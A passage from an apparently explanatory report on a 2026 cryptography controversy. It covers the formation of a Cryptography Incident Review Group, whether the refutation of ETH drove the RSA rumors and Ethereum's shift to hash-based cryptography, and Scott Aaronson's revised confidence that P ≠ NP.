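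Cryptographers have also tried to create an independent source of advice. On 29 November, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that they had set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group while there was still no public evidence of a practical break. The group advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people affected. Its 21 members include Green and Ryan Williams, one of the three theorists who took on OpenAI's ETH manuscript. The group could examine a finding in confidence and state publicly how serious it is, but only if the companies share the details.

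### How ETH figures in these warnings

The failure of ETH is not a stated reason for any of these warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention ETH in their statement of 5 December. Outsiders cannot check what mathematics the unpublished methods use, so the statement is the only evidence on this point. The refutation may have indirectly influenced the RSA rumor, which grew out of speculation in the month when the companies published the refutation.

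Ethereum's change of plans also does not seem to be a response to the refutation, despite its timing. On 6 December Buterin said that developers had spent the past five weeks reworking the plans, so they started within about a week of the refutation. But they are moving to cryptography based on hash functions, which a faster algorithm for 3-SAT would threaten first. The formula for inverting a hash function is much smaller than the formula for breaking an elliptic curve. Buterin's stated reason was the fear of an attack on the structure of elliptic curves, and the move makes sense as a response to that.

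Only Aaronson (2026) drew an explicit conclusion from the refutation, and it was about P versus NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, he wrote that the refutation had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and his confidence rose to 96%. In his post of 27 November he explained that even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that RSA is secure.
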